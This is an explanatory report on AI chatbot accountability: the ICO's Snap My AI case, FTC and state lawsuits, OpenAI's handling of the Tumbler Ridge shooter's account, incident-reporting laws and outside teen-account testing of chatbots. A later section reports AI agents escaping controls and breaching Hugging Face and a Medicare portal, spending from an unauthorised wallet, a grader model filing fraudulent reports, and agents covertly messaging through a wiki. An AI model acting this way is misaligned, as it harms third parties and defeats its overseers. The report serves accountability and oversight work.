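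### Getting hold of the assessment

Snap began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023. It dated its first assessment Friday 24 February and released My AI the following Monday to subscribers of Snapchat+, the paid version of the app. On 19 April it made the chatbot available to all its UK users.

Snap sometimes tries new features on Snapchat+ first, to see how its most engaged users receive them. The trial group for My AI was unusually young. Between 1 March and 18 April, about 35.5% of My AI's daily UK users were aged 13 to 17, compared with about 14.5% of Snapchat's daily UK users, according to figures Snap supplied in 2024.

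Snap had asked for a meeting with the ICO in March, but it took place on 20 April, the day after the full launch. When the ICO asked informally for the assessment, Snap called it a "live document" and said it was "not minded to share it at this stage". The ICO sent a formal information notice on 19 May demanding every version. Snap handed over the newest version a week later and three older ones, with redactions, on 31 May. It said the redactions covered internal links and were for security reasons. The ICO insisted on unredacted copies and had all four by 5 June.

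Two of those four versions are dated 19 May, when the ICO sent its notice, and 26 May, when Snap first responded. If the ICO had asked only for the current assessment, it would not have seen what Snap had written before the launch.

The ICO opened an investigation on 23 June and issued a preliminary enforcement notice on 6 October. Its proposed order would have made Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until the ICO had approved a revised assessment, which in practice would have meant switching the chatbot off in the UK. The Commissioner said the provisional findings suggested "a worrying failure" to identify the risks, according to the press release in Finextra's *ICO issues enforcement notice to Snap Inc over AI chatbot failings*. Snap submitted a fifth version of the assessment on 22 November and argued its case at a hearing in December. On 21 May 2024 the ICO decided that the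 fifth version met the legal requirement and closed the case without ordering anything.

### What the law asks for

The UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, requires a data protection impact assessment before a company starts using personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The assessment must contain:

- a systematic description of what the company will do with the data, and why
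- an assessment of whether this is necessary and proportionate
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms
- the measures the company plans to take against those risks

If a high risk remains despite those measures, the company must consult the ICO before it starts.

"Rights and freedoms" covers more than privacy. The ICO takes the phrase to mean the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, and it expects a company to consider any harm its processing may cause. The assessment can therefore include bad advice from a chatbot, and the first risk in the fifth version of Snap's assessment is that My AI might give biased, harmful or misleading answers.

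The legal standard for these assessments is fairly lenient. In a case about police use of facial recognition, the High Court held that a company or public body must exercise reasonable judgment after reasonable enquiry, and that it fails to do so if its approach is "demonstrably false" or clearly lacking. The ICO therefore has much less room to reject a careful assessment whose conclusions it doubts than to reject a careless one.

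### How the fifth version differed

| | First four versions, February to May 2023 | Fifth version, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Users aged 13 to 17 | Said that being young "compounded" the risks, and rated them with no reasons | Assessed teenagers separately against the 15 principles of the ICO's children's code |
| Novelty of the technology | Compared My AI briefly with search engines and older chatbots | Discussed whether generative AI would lead people to share more, or more sensitive, data |
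| Data involved | Gave no user numbers and did not clearly describe the sensitive data | Gave user numbers, retention periods and types of sensitive data, such as health and sexual orientation |
| Mitigation measures | Cited internal policies without explaining them; the first two versions had no measures specific to children | Explained what each measure would do, and why Snap had rejected the alternatives |

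In the fifth version, Snap rated the likelihood and severity of each risk, combined them into an overall level, and then rated the risk that remained after mitigation. It considered it "probable" that teenagers would see unsuitable content or advertisements and the possible harm "significant", so the overall risk was high, which it judged its measures reduced to medium. It rated the possible harm from profiling vulnerable teenagers as equally severe but the likelihood as "remote", so the overall risk was medium. Snap rated the remaining risk as low because, it wrote, neither it nor Microsoft, which supplied the advertisements, profiled users to deliver them in My AI.

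The earlier versions had only the one-word ratings. An outsider can dispute Snap's reasoning about profiling or check it against the contract with Microsoft, but a rating of "medium" alone leaves little to dispute or check.

The ICO also found a mismatch between the assessment and the app. The first three versions of the assessment relied on a pop-up that told new users not to share confidential or sensitive information. Snap later removed this instruction from the pop-up without explaining why, leaving it only on a support page. It introduced a revised pop-up in December 2023, after the ICO objected.

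Some of the improvement was only in the documentation. By July 2023, Snap was already telling OpenAI's model when a user's stated age was between 13 and 17, a safeguard for teenagers that its first two assessments had not mentioned. But Snap also made changes that reached users, and by February 2024 parents could switch My AI off on a teenager's account.

### The box marked "high"

In all four early versions, Snap rated the risk to 13-to-17-year-olds as high even after its measures, and marked it "accepted". On its face, this meant Snap should have consulted the ICO before the launch, but it had not.

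Snap replied that the rating was a clerical mistake. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive said that staff had met between 22 and 24 February and concluded that the remaining risk was medium. The executive said that someone had recorded it wrongly and nobody had noticed as the team updated the document. The ICO accepted this explanation, though it observed that Snap had described its process as "careful, thorough and rigorous" and that there was "some inconsistency" in Snap's account of the error.

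The explanation could well be true, since people copy old tables into new drafts. But a statement Snap made to defend itself outweighed four documents from the time of the launch. Snap also had a practical reason to prefer "medium", because the ICO has up to eight weeks to advise a company that consults it, and Snap finished its first assessment three days before the release. Any company in a hurry has the same incentive, and this rule lets the company choose the rating.

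### What approval meant

The ICO found that Snap complied "as of 22 November 2023", almost nine months after My AI's release. It called the risk assessment in the earlier versions "cursory" but never made a final finding that Snap had broken the law by launching My AI with them. An enforcement notice requires a company to take specific steps, which Snap had already taken by then.

Lawyers outside the case drew fairly positive lessons from it. Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons pointed to how Snap had engaged with the ICO and changed its mind. Slaughter and May's *Insights from the ICO's Snap decision on GenAI enforcement* described the ICO as keeping its promise to be a pro-innovation regulator, "for now". These views have some merit, since the threat of a shutdown led Snap to produce a far more thorough assessment in less than seven weeks, and British users kept the chatbot throughout.

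The timing sets a poor example, though. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO told the industry to deal with data protection risks before bringing products to market. But a company that looked at Snap's case might reasonably decide to launch first and write the proper assessment if the ICO complained.

The ICO did not rule on whether Snap had a lawful basis for using the data or whether it kept the data too long. On several points, the ICO accepted that Snap had considered a question but did not endorse Snap's answer. One such answer was that people would be "more tentative" with My AI than with traditional online services.

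That conclusion looks doubtful. Snap's internal material from April 2023 described My AI as an "AI best friend". *When AI Becomes Your Child’s Best Friend*, by SOMI, a Dutch campaign group that is challenging Snap, includes a Dutch survey of about 1,100 people aged 16 to 34. The survey found that 51% of those who used AI sometimes shared personal information with a chatbot, and 23% sometimes told it more than they told the person closest to them. It covers chatbots in general, but it suggests that many young people are not tentative with them.

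The ICO also did not establish that My AI behaved safely. Its published decision gives no failure rate and describes no tests of the chatbot. Suppose Lark, the invented company, tells its model when a user is under 18 and rates the remaining risk of sexual replies as medium. Testers then send 1,000 prompts from a teenager's account. Lark's assessment would read the same whether the chatbot failed 20 times or 200, unless someone added the figure.

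Snap kept a daily log of problems with My AI's responses from April to June 2023, and the ICO obtained it. The ICO cited the log as evidence that Snap was processing sensitive data, such as users' ethnic origin and sexual orientation, but published nothing about how often My AI had given bad answers or what Snap did about them.

### The complaint the FTC never filed

In the United States, the FTC focused on the harm itself. On 16 January 2025, it announced that it had referred a complaint against Snap to the Justice Department over My AI and "the allegedly resulting risks and harms to young users". According to the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025), the investigation grew out of a check on Snap's compliance with a 2014 settlement and gave the FTC "reason to believe" that Snap was breaking the law or about to do so. That is the threshold for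 bringing a case, and a court might still have disagreed.

The FTC must refer a case to the Justice Department when a company has violated a settlement or when the agency wants civil penalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025). The three Democratic commissioners voted to refer the Snap case four days before President Trump took office. The FTC recorded the two Republicans, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, as absent from the closed meeting.

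In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025), Ferguson called that meeting "farcical". He argued that the complaint misread the FTC Act and conflicted with the First Amendment, and he promised a fuller statement if the Justice Department filed the complaint. Because the complaint was secret, neither he nor Snap could set out their objections in detail. Snap said the complaint rested on inaccuracies, lacked concrete evidence and identified no tangible harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users* (2025).

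The FTC does not usually announce referrals, but said it announced this one in the public interest. This was unfair to Snap, because the FTC accused it publicly without publishing the evidence. It also did little to help parents, who learned that something might be wrong with My AI but not what the problem was.

Ferguson became chairman later that month. In September, Rebecca Slaughter, one of the Democrats who had voted for the referral, told CNBC that "the public does not know what has happened to that complaint", according to Newsio's *FTC commissioner questions status of Snap AI chatbot complaint* (2025). Snap's *2025 Annual Report* states that the Justice Department did not act within the legal time limit, so the complaint went back to the FTC, which had taken no further action. In May 2026 the FTC's page on the case still listed only the two statements from January 2025.

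Less than a week after Slaughter's interview, the FTC required Snap and six other companies to answer its chatbot questionnaire. Snap therefore had to give records on My AI to an agency that had already investigated the product and voted to sue.

### What Snap's engineers wrote

Utah sued Snap on 30 June 2025, partly over My AI. The state had obtained internal records with a subpoena the year before but had to black out the details of the launch in the public complaint, according to KSL's *Utah sues Snapchat for 'deceptive,' addictive features, saying the app harms children*. Most of the redactions were lifted a month later, revealing messages in which senior engineering managers called the My AI rollout "reckless" because Snap had not tested it enough, News From The States reported. Employees also warned that the chatbot "can be tricked into saying just about anything", according to Deseret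 News' *Utah lawsuit reveals alarming Snapchat data on child exploitation* (2025).

These messages are hard to reconcile with the witness statement the ICO had accepted a year earlier, in which Snap's executive said the company had effectively mitigated every high risk before the launch. However, Utah picked the messages to help its case, and engineers can exaggerate in a chat. The ICO's decision does not mention any such messages. The ICO had asked for specified documents about the launch and the risk assessment process, whereas the FTC, in its questionnaire, demands all documents about concerns that staff raised.

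West Virginia filed its own suit on 5 November 2026, alleging that Snap released My AI after only brief testing. The complaint cites tests reported by The Washington Post in which My AI told a user who claimed to be 15 how to hide the smell of alcohol and marijuana, according to *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the attorney general's announcement.

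The state also alleges that My AI can get a child's location even when the child has used Ghost Mode to hide it from friends. The ICO's decision suggests how this could happen. Snap told the ICO that it passed a user's city or region to OpenAI if the user had allowed Snapchat to see their location. Turning on Ghost Mode would not necessarily withdraw that permission, though a fifteen-year-old could reasonably think it did.

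## OpenAI's incident records and the duty to report

The records in the Snap case dealt with risks to users in general, but AI companies also keep records on individual users whose conversations are flagged. In February 2026, Canada's government wanted to know about one such user. On 10 February, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The dead included five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

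### What OpenAI knew in June 2025

The most direct source is a letter that Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, sent to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. O'Leary (2026) writes that an automated system detected the user's account and that human reviewers then considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

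The letter does not describe the conversations or identify who made the decision. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, writes that the conversations included scenarios involving gun violence. CP24 (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its staff considered a referral and concluded that the interactions did not warrant one. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* relays press reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity, that some of them wanted to contact Canadian police, and that the company's leaders decided against it. This account is second-hand, and it is also partisan because Edelson is a law firm pressing OpenAI to disclose more. An internal record of the reviewers' recommendations and the name of the person who made the final decision would settle the matter, but OpenAI has not published one.

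OpenAI had a previously arranged meeting with British Columbia's government the day after the shooting. According to the province, the company did not mention the account at the meeting and asked for a police contact the following day (Seek Your Sounds). After the killer's name became public, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. It gave that account to the police.

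### What Canada asked for and what changed

Four federal ministers met OpenAI on 24 February and asked for a direct line between the company and Canadian police. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, had demanded details of AI platforms' safety protocols, according to The Logic. Two days after the meeting, OpenAI agreed to the direct line. It also promised to get better at catching banned users who return and to periodically review the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence.

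OpenAI made a larger change to its rule on referrals. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider telling the police. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

She also writes that this work with experts began "several months ago", which suggests that OpenAI had started loosening its criteria before the shooting. If so, it could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned for violence, but her letter does not mention any such review. Whenever a company changes a threshold, an auditor should ask whether it reviewed old cases against the new one, because those cases are still on file.

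OpenAI justified a high threshold by saying that over-enforcement can cause distress, for example when police turn up at a user's home. Whether that justifies a particular threshold depends on numbers OpenAI has not published. Suppose that Lark, the invented company, flags 20,000 accounts a year for violent content, and that ten of them belong to people who will attack someone. With a strict rule, Lark refers 200 accounts and catches four of the ten. With a looser rule, it refers 4,000 and catches eight. Each additional attacker identified requires 950 additional referrals, nearly all of them about people who would have hurt nobody. Reasonable people could prefer either rule, but they would need Lark's counts to compare them.

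Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary" but "grossly insufficient", according to The Next Web (2026).

The province's privacy regulator, the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner (OIPC), has had less success than the ministers. In February it asked OpenAI for its policies and practices and for its chatbot's specific interactions with the killer. OpenAI did not comply, so in June the regulator opened an investigation, and in September it ordered the company to produce the records. On 27 October, in a release listed in OIPC's *Newsroom*, the regulator announced that OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order. OpenAI's legal arguments are not public and may be sound. The British regulator had every version of Snap's risk assessment 17 days after its formal demand, while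 the Canadian regulator was still waiting eight months after its February request.

In September, Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that an American journalist had obtained some of the conversations and found that ChatGPT had taught the killer how to get around its safeguards. O’Leary's letter treats the case as a user breaking the rules. If the journalist is right, the chatbot's replies were part of the incident too, and a record of only the user's messages would miss the product's failure. British Columbia's attorney general responded by asking Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

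The federal government had introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June. It would create a Digital Safety Commission with strong investigative powers over chatbot services and social media (DLA Piper 2026). Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots* adds that chatbot services would have to be transparent about their reporting thresholds in crises, and that the Commission could conduct audits and inspections. The bill would therefore expose a rule like the one OpenAI applied in June 2025.

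It would also require companies to refer conversations about suicide, self-harm or harming others to crisis services. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a campaign group, objects that a company can find those conversations only by monitoring all the lawful ones, which would discourage people from discussing crime, extremism or their own mental health (*Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*). The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy has a similar worry about mandatory reports to the police. It adds that such reports apply only when harm is already imminent, which is too late to correct a dangerous design.

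The objection to surveillance is weaker for OpenAI than for a company that does not scan chats, because OpenAI's systems were already scanning for violence in June 2025. A legal duty would add disclosure to outsiders. A regulator could learn how well the threshold works from anonymous counts of flags, reviews and referrals, without anyone sending a private conversation to the police.

### The agents that broke into other people's systems

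OpenAI has been more forthcoming about a different kind of incident. In July 2026, models it was testing escaped their controls and compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then set up a public page on misbehaviour by its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, for example by browsing the web or running programs. By 16 October the page described 19 cases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

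Most of the cases date from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had denied it access. In another, on 26 June, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI found out in September. In the most recent case, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports on an evaluation. That case is a reason for caution about audits in which one language model grades another's answers.

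These agents were mostly internal models in training or testing, not the ChatGPT that teenagers use. Their incident records are still relevant because they show how OpenAI notices a failure, rates it and decides whom to tell.

The Medicare case is the best documented, because an Australian senator asked for the correspondence and a minister tabled almost 100 pages of it in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant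 for tip-offs from the public.

OpenAI took about 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to report it by email. Staff at Services Australia read the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reported that the incident might have affected three other government systems.

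According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. An unfinished investigation is a poor reason to delay telling a system's owner about a weakness, since only the owner can fix it. Waiting is sensible before a public announcement, which could alert other attackers to an unfixed weakness.

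On 16 September OpenAI announced a procedure for such cases. Any employee may flag one for review by the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI gives itself six business days to publish a case that is ready for disclosure and 12 to publish one that needs a minor investigation (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer, with no fixed limit. Counting from 12 August, the two deadlines would have fallen on 20 and 28 August, but the Medicare breach involved a third party, so it would probably have had no deadline. Staff whom managers overrule may take a case to senior leaders, but this gives them none of the legal protection an outside whistleblower would want.

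The procedure also depends on how OpenAI classifies an event. OpenAI treated one breach as a security incident and disclosed it the next day. When its agents used a German wiki as a message board, the company saw this as another example of behaviour it had already described in its research, SiliconANGLE reports. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose the episode for weeks. The website's owner would presumably have wanted to be told, however OpenAI classified it.

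Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that the framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. None of those categories fits a user who describes a shooting to ChatGPT. A chatbot that flirts with a 14-year-old would not clearly fit either, unless OpenAI counted the flirting as an unauthorised action. OpenAI has no comparable public page for harm to its users.

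### What an incident record should hold

A useful incident record lets an outsider reconstruct what happened and how the company reacted. Comparing OpenAI's two cases shows which of these basic facts are public.

| Entry | Medicare portal | Tumbler Ridge account |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 19 June 2026 | Chats up to June 2025; shooting on 10 February 2026 |
| When the company found out | By 12 August 2026 | June 2025 for the first account; after the shooting for the second |
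| Severity | Non-public files reached | Below the threshold for telling police in June 2025 |
| People affected | No patients, as far as OpenAI could tell | Eight dead besides the killer, about 25 injured |
| Cause | An internal model without the usual safeguards | OpenAI has not explained the role of ChatGPT's replies |
| Whom OpenAI told, and when | Services Australia, 10 September 2026 | Police, after the shooting |
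| Who made the decision, and who disagreed | Not public | Not public |

(The number of injured comes from the police, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported.)

The record needs separate dates for the event and its discovery, because nearly every legal deadline runs from discovery. With both dates, a regulator can see when a company is slow to discover events, even if it files each report on time. Dates can be hard for outsiders to establish. Forlini puts OpenAI's earliest published case in January, while Fried and Sabin describe one that began the previous October.

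Each severity rating needs a written scale and a stated reason, or the meaning of "critical" will shift from week to week. OpenAI labelled as critical two of the four cases it added in October. The record should also keep the first rating after someone changes it, so that others can learn from the change. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the most revealing fact is that reviewers put the account below the threshold in June 2025 and OpenAI later said it would refer the same account.

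The entry for cause should record the model version, system prompt and filters in use, and whether the fault was in the model, the settings or a human decision. For the June 2025 account, the entry would include ChatGPT's replies. It should also record how the company checked that its fix worked, not just list promised improvements.

### The FTC's demands of October 2026

OpenAI chooses what goes on its disclosure page. On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands that could reach information the companies left out. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News but declined to say more. The public details come from one unnamed person, who told Curi that each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards,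 marketing and privacy policies. According to the same person, the FTC also plans to make top executives testify about their products and to send demands to outside AI organisations later.

The FTC's investigation of OpenAI began in the summer and also covers other AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC".

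Unlike the 6(b) order that OpenAI received in September 2025, a civil investigative demand must state the conduct under investigation and the applicable law, and it can require oral testimony. If Lark writes in answer to a study order that its "cross-functional leadership group" reviewed an incident, FTC staff can't immediately question anyone about that answer. At a hearing, they can ask an executive under oath who took part in the review, when she first heard of the incident and why the company waited 29 days.

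A study report may leave the companies anonymous, while an investigation may end in a complaint or settlement that names the company and from which the public may learn a good deal. An investigation may also end without any public disclosure, as seems to have happened with the Snap referral.

The request for marketing documents shows how the FTC might build a case. The FTC enforces a general ban on deceptive practices, so its staff can compare a company's public safety claims with its incident records and look for contradictions. It could use this approach even though a break-in at an Australian government website does not obviously injure American consumers. If Lark advertised that its agent "always asks before it acts" while its logs contained 40 purchases nobody had approved, the mismatch could be illegal even if no customer lost money.

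On the same day, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. They still have to prove this. Discovery in their suit could produce the consumer records missing from the disclosure page, as it did in New Mexico's case against Meta. The states have no duty to combine what they obtain with other companies' records.

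### Which incidents the law makes reportable

Subpoenas and lawsuits begin once somebody suspects a problem. A duty to report is supposed to work earlier, by requiring the company to disclose the problem before anyone asks. Several such duties now apply to AI companies, or soon will, but they mostly don't cover OpenAI's two cases.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, does more than protect whistleblowers. Developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The act recognises four kinds of critical incident:

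- access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), or changes to or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage)
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

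The Medicare agent injured nobody and stole no weights. Its conduct would be reportable only if it had deceived OpenAI itself in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe, and nothing in the published timeline suggests that it did. Tumbler Ridge does not qualify either, because eight deaths and about 25 injuries are below the catastrophic threshold, and a user who discusses violence with a chatbot has not made the developer lose control of it. The duty to warn within 24 hours covers only incidents that already meet one of the four definitions, so a dangerous user alone does not trigger it.

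The public will learn little about even the incidents that must be reported. California's reporting form must cover the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The state exempts the reports from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

SB 243, another California law in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. It defines these as chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, so a general assistant such as ChatGPT may well count. Operators must publish a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they have for detecting and responding to suicidal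 thoughts. The reports must not identify anyone.

This law comes closest to addressing everyday harm from a consumer AI product, but it requires only an annual count, with no description of individual incidents. It does not cover threats to other people, so it would not have applied to the June 2025 account. A high count is also ambiguous. Lark might report 9,000 referrals because its users are unusually troubled, because it detects distress well, or because its filter sends a helpline number to anyone who writes that an exam "killed" them.

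New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its final form closely follows California's SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline. A large developer must report a critical incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The deadline applies only to incidents that fit the definition, so the result for both of OpenAI's cases is probably the same as in California.

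The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of the EU's fundamental rights rules. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A separate duty will cover high-risk systems, but the EU postponed its rules for those systems in July 2026 and they do not apply yet.

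The word "indirectly" might cover the Tumbler Ridge killings if ChatGPT's replies contributed to them. Even so, there was no death to report in June 2025, when a warning could have helped. The Medicare breach did no damage that clearly fits the list. However, OpenAI has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers, which lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches and calls for an initial report within five days of the company learning that its model was involved. If the breach was serious enough, and if the code covers an unreleased model's attack on a country outside the EU, OpenAI should have told the EU's AI Office by about 17 August. That was more than three weeks before Services Australia found out, and the code itself would not have required anyone to tell the Australian government.

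The US federal mandate is the broadest and the least defined. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a body President Trump created and FTC chairman Ferguson co-chairs, announced that all AI companies must immediately notify and remediate when incidents occur. Curi and Stanciuc each report the mandate in a sentence, and neither mentions a definition of an incident, a statute behind the mandate or a penalty for ignoring it.

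| Rule | Deadline | Tumbler Ridge | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Not reportable | Probably not reportable |
| California SB 243 | Yearly, from July 2027 | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Not reportable | Probably not reportable |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay; 5 days for serious cyberattacks under the voluntary code | Possibly, after the deaths | Possibly, under the code |
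| US federal mandate | Immediately | Probably not, if it covers only misbehaving AI | Probably, had it existed in August |

The table applies each rule as if it had been in force at the time, and it shows two gaps. The rules on powerful models cover catastrophes, so they leave out a break-in that ends without injury, although it may be the best warning of a worse one. The consumer rule covers suicide risk and requires only totals. None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell anyone about the June 2025 account before the shooting, because incident reporting deals mainly with harm that has already happened, and OpenAI was making a decision about a person who might do harm. A duty to warn the police would need its own threshold and would bring the privacy problems that critics of Bill C-34 describe.

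Federal preemption, in which national law displaces state law, could remove some of these duties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but it exempted child safety laws from the preemption he wanted Congress to pass. Neither an executive order nor an announcement by the Super Intelligence Force can cancel a state law by itself. Under SB 53, California may let developers comply by meeting a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict. The October mandate would need a definition and a text before anyone could compare it with SB 53.

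### Can a state compel these reports?

The same executive order singled out state laws that compel AI companies to report information in violation of the First Amendment. Companies that argue a reporting law violates the First Amendment can cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* as precedent, which the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit decided in September 2024.

A California law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report to the state attorney general twice a year on how they moderated content. They had to disclose whether their terms of service defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, how they enforced any such rules, and how many posts they had acted on. X sued, arguing that the law forced it to take public positions on controversial subjects and exposed it to pressure to remove lawful speech. The court agreed that the reports went beyond commercial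 facts, applied strict scrutiny, and found that the provisions probably failed it. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce them.

A month before that ruling, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had found similar fault with a California law on children's privacy. The law required online services to assess in writing the risk that children would encounter harmful content, and to plan how to reduce it. The court held that this requirement probably compelled companies to give opinions about speech, even though the state would keep the assessments confidential. A state would face the same objection if it demanded a written opinion on whether a chatbot's political or sexual conversations harm teenagers.

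In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed governments to require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell, if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. Carmakers report defects and drug companies report side effects, and nobody thinks they are taking sides in a public debate. The time an agent entered a government server, the version of the model and the date the company told the server's owner are facts of the same kind.

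That reply is convincing for the Medicare breach but less so for chatbots, whose product is text. A company could argue that deciding which of its chatbot's answers are "harmful" is an editorial judgment, and that a law requiring it to count them forces it to adopt the state's view. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In May 2025, in a mother's suit against Character.AI over her son's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that the output was protected speech.

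Much therefore depends on how a state words the form. SB 243's count of crisis referrals is fairly safe, because it records something the company did. SB 53 requires a company to explain why an incident qualifies as critical, which is a judgment, but one about physical danger rather than opinions. For a teenager's chatbot, a legislature could ask how many times the company's own classifier detected a breach of its own rules, under which version, and what the company did next. X's complaint about having to adopt the state's categories would have much less force here, because the company would be reporting against its own standard. But such a report would leave out harmful conduct that the company's rules allow, as Meta's old rules allowed a chatbot to flirt with a child.

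## Testing consumer chatbots from outside the company

Regulators can gather some evidence about a chatbot without a subpoena. Anyone can open an account with a teenager's date of birth, ask difficult questions and record the answers. Meta has paid people to test its rivals' chatbots this way.

WIRED reported in June 2026 that hundreds of contractors working on Meta's behalf had posed as under-18s to test OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI. A firm called Covalen ran the project, which was still active in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*. The contractors opened accounts with false names and birth dates, sent prompts and images, and copied the replies into spreadsheets. One round, which ended in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts.

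WIRED obtained one of these spreadsheets, which listed 3,748 prompts. Several hundred were about suicide or self-harm, several hundred others were about eating disorders, and at least 239 were sexual or romantic. In one prompt, the contractor wrote as a pregnant 13-year-old who wanted to know where to buy pills.

OpenAI, Google and Character.AI did not know that Meta was testing their chatbots, according to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*. Character.AI said the tests broke its terms of service, and OpenAI said it was looking into the matter. Google had not approved the tests but could not tell whether they broke its terms.

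Meta called its testing of rivals' chatbots "a responsible, industry-standard practice" and said it did not train its models on their answers. Such comparisons are useful because a company's failure rate is easier to interpret next to a competitor's. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, reviewed some of the prompts. She thought a long project with fake child accounts went beyond the industry standard, and warned that safety could become "a convenient cover for anticompetitive practices". Meta published no results, so parents could not learn which chatbot responded best to a suicidal child, and rivals could not fix the faults Meta had found.

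According to TechSpot, The Wall Street Journal tested Meta's chatbots for months and reported in April 2025 that they would take part in sexual role-play, including with users who said they were minors. Meta dismissed the tests as "manufactured" and hypothetical. Meta's contractors finished their 45,000 prompts four months later.

Academics, journalists and campaign groups use much the same method as Meta and break many of the same rules. But they usually publish their results and have no rival chatbot to improve. They also have far less money to defend themselves if a company objects.

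### What independent testers found

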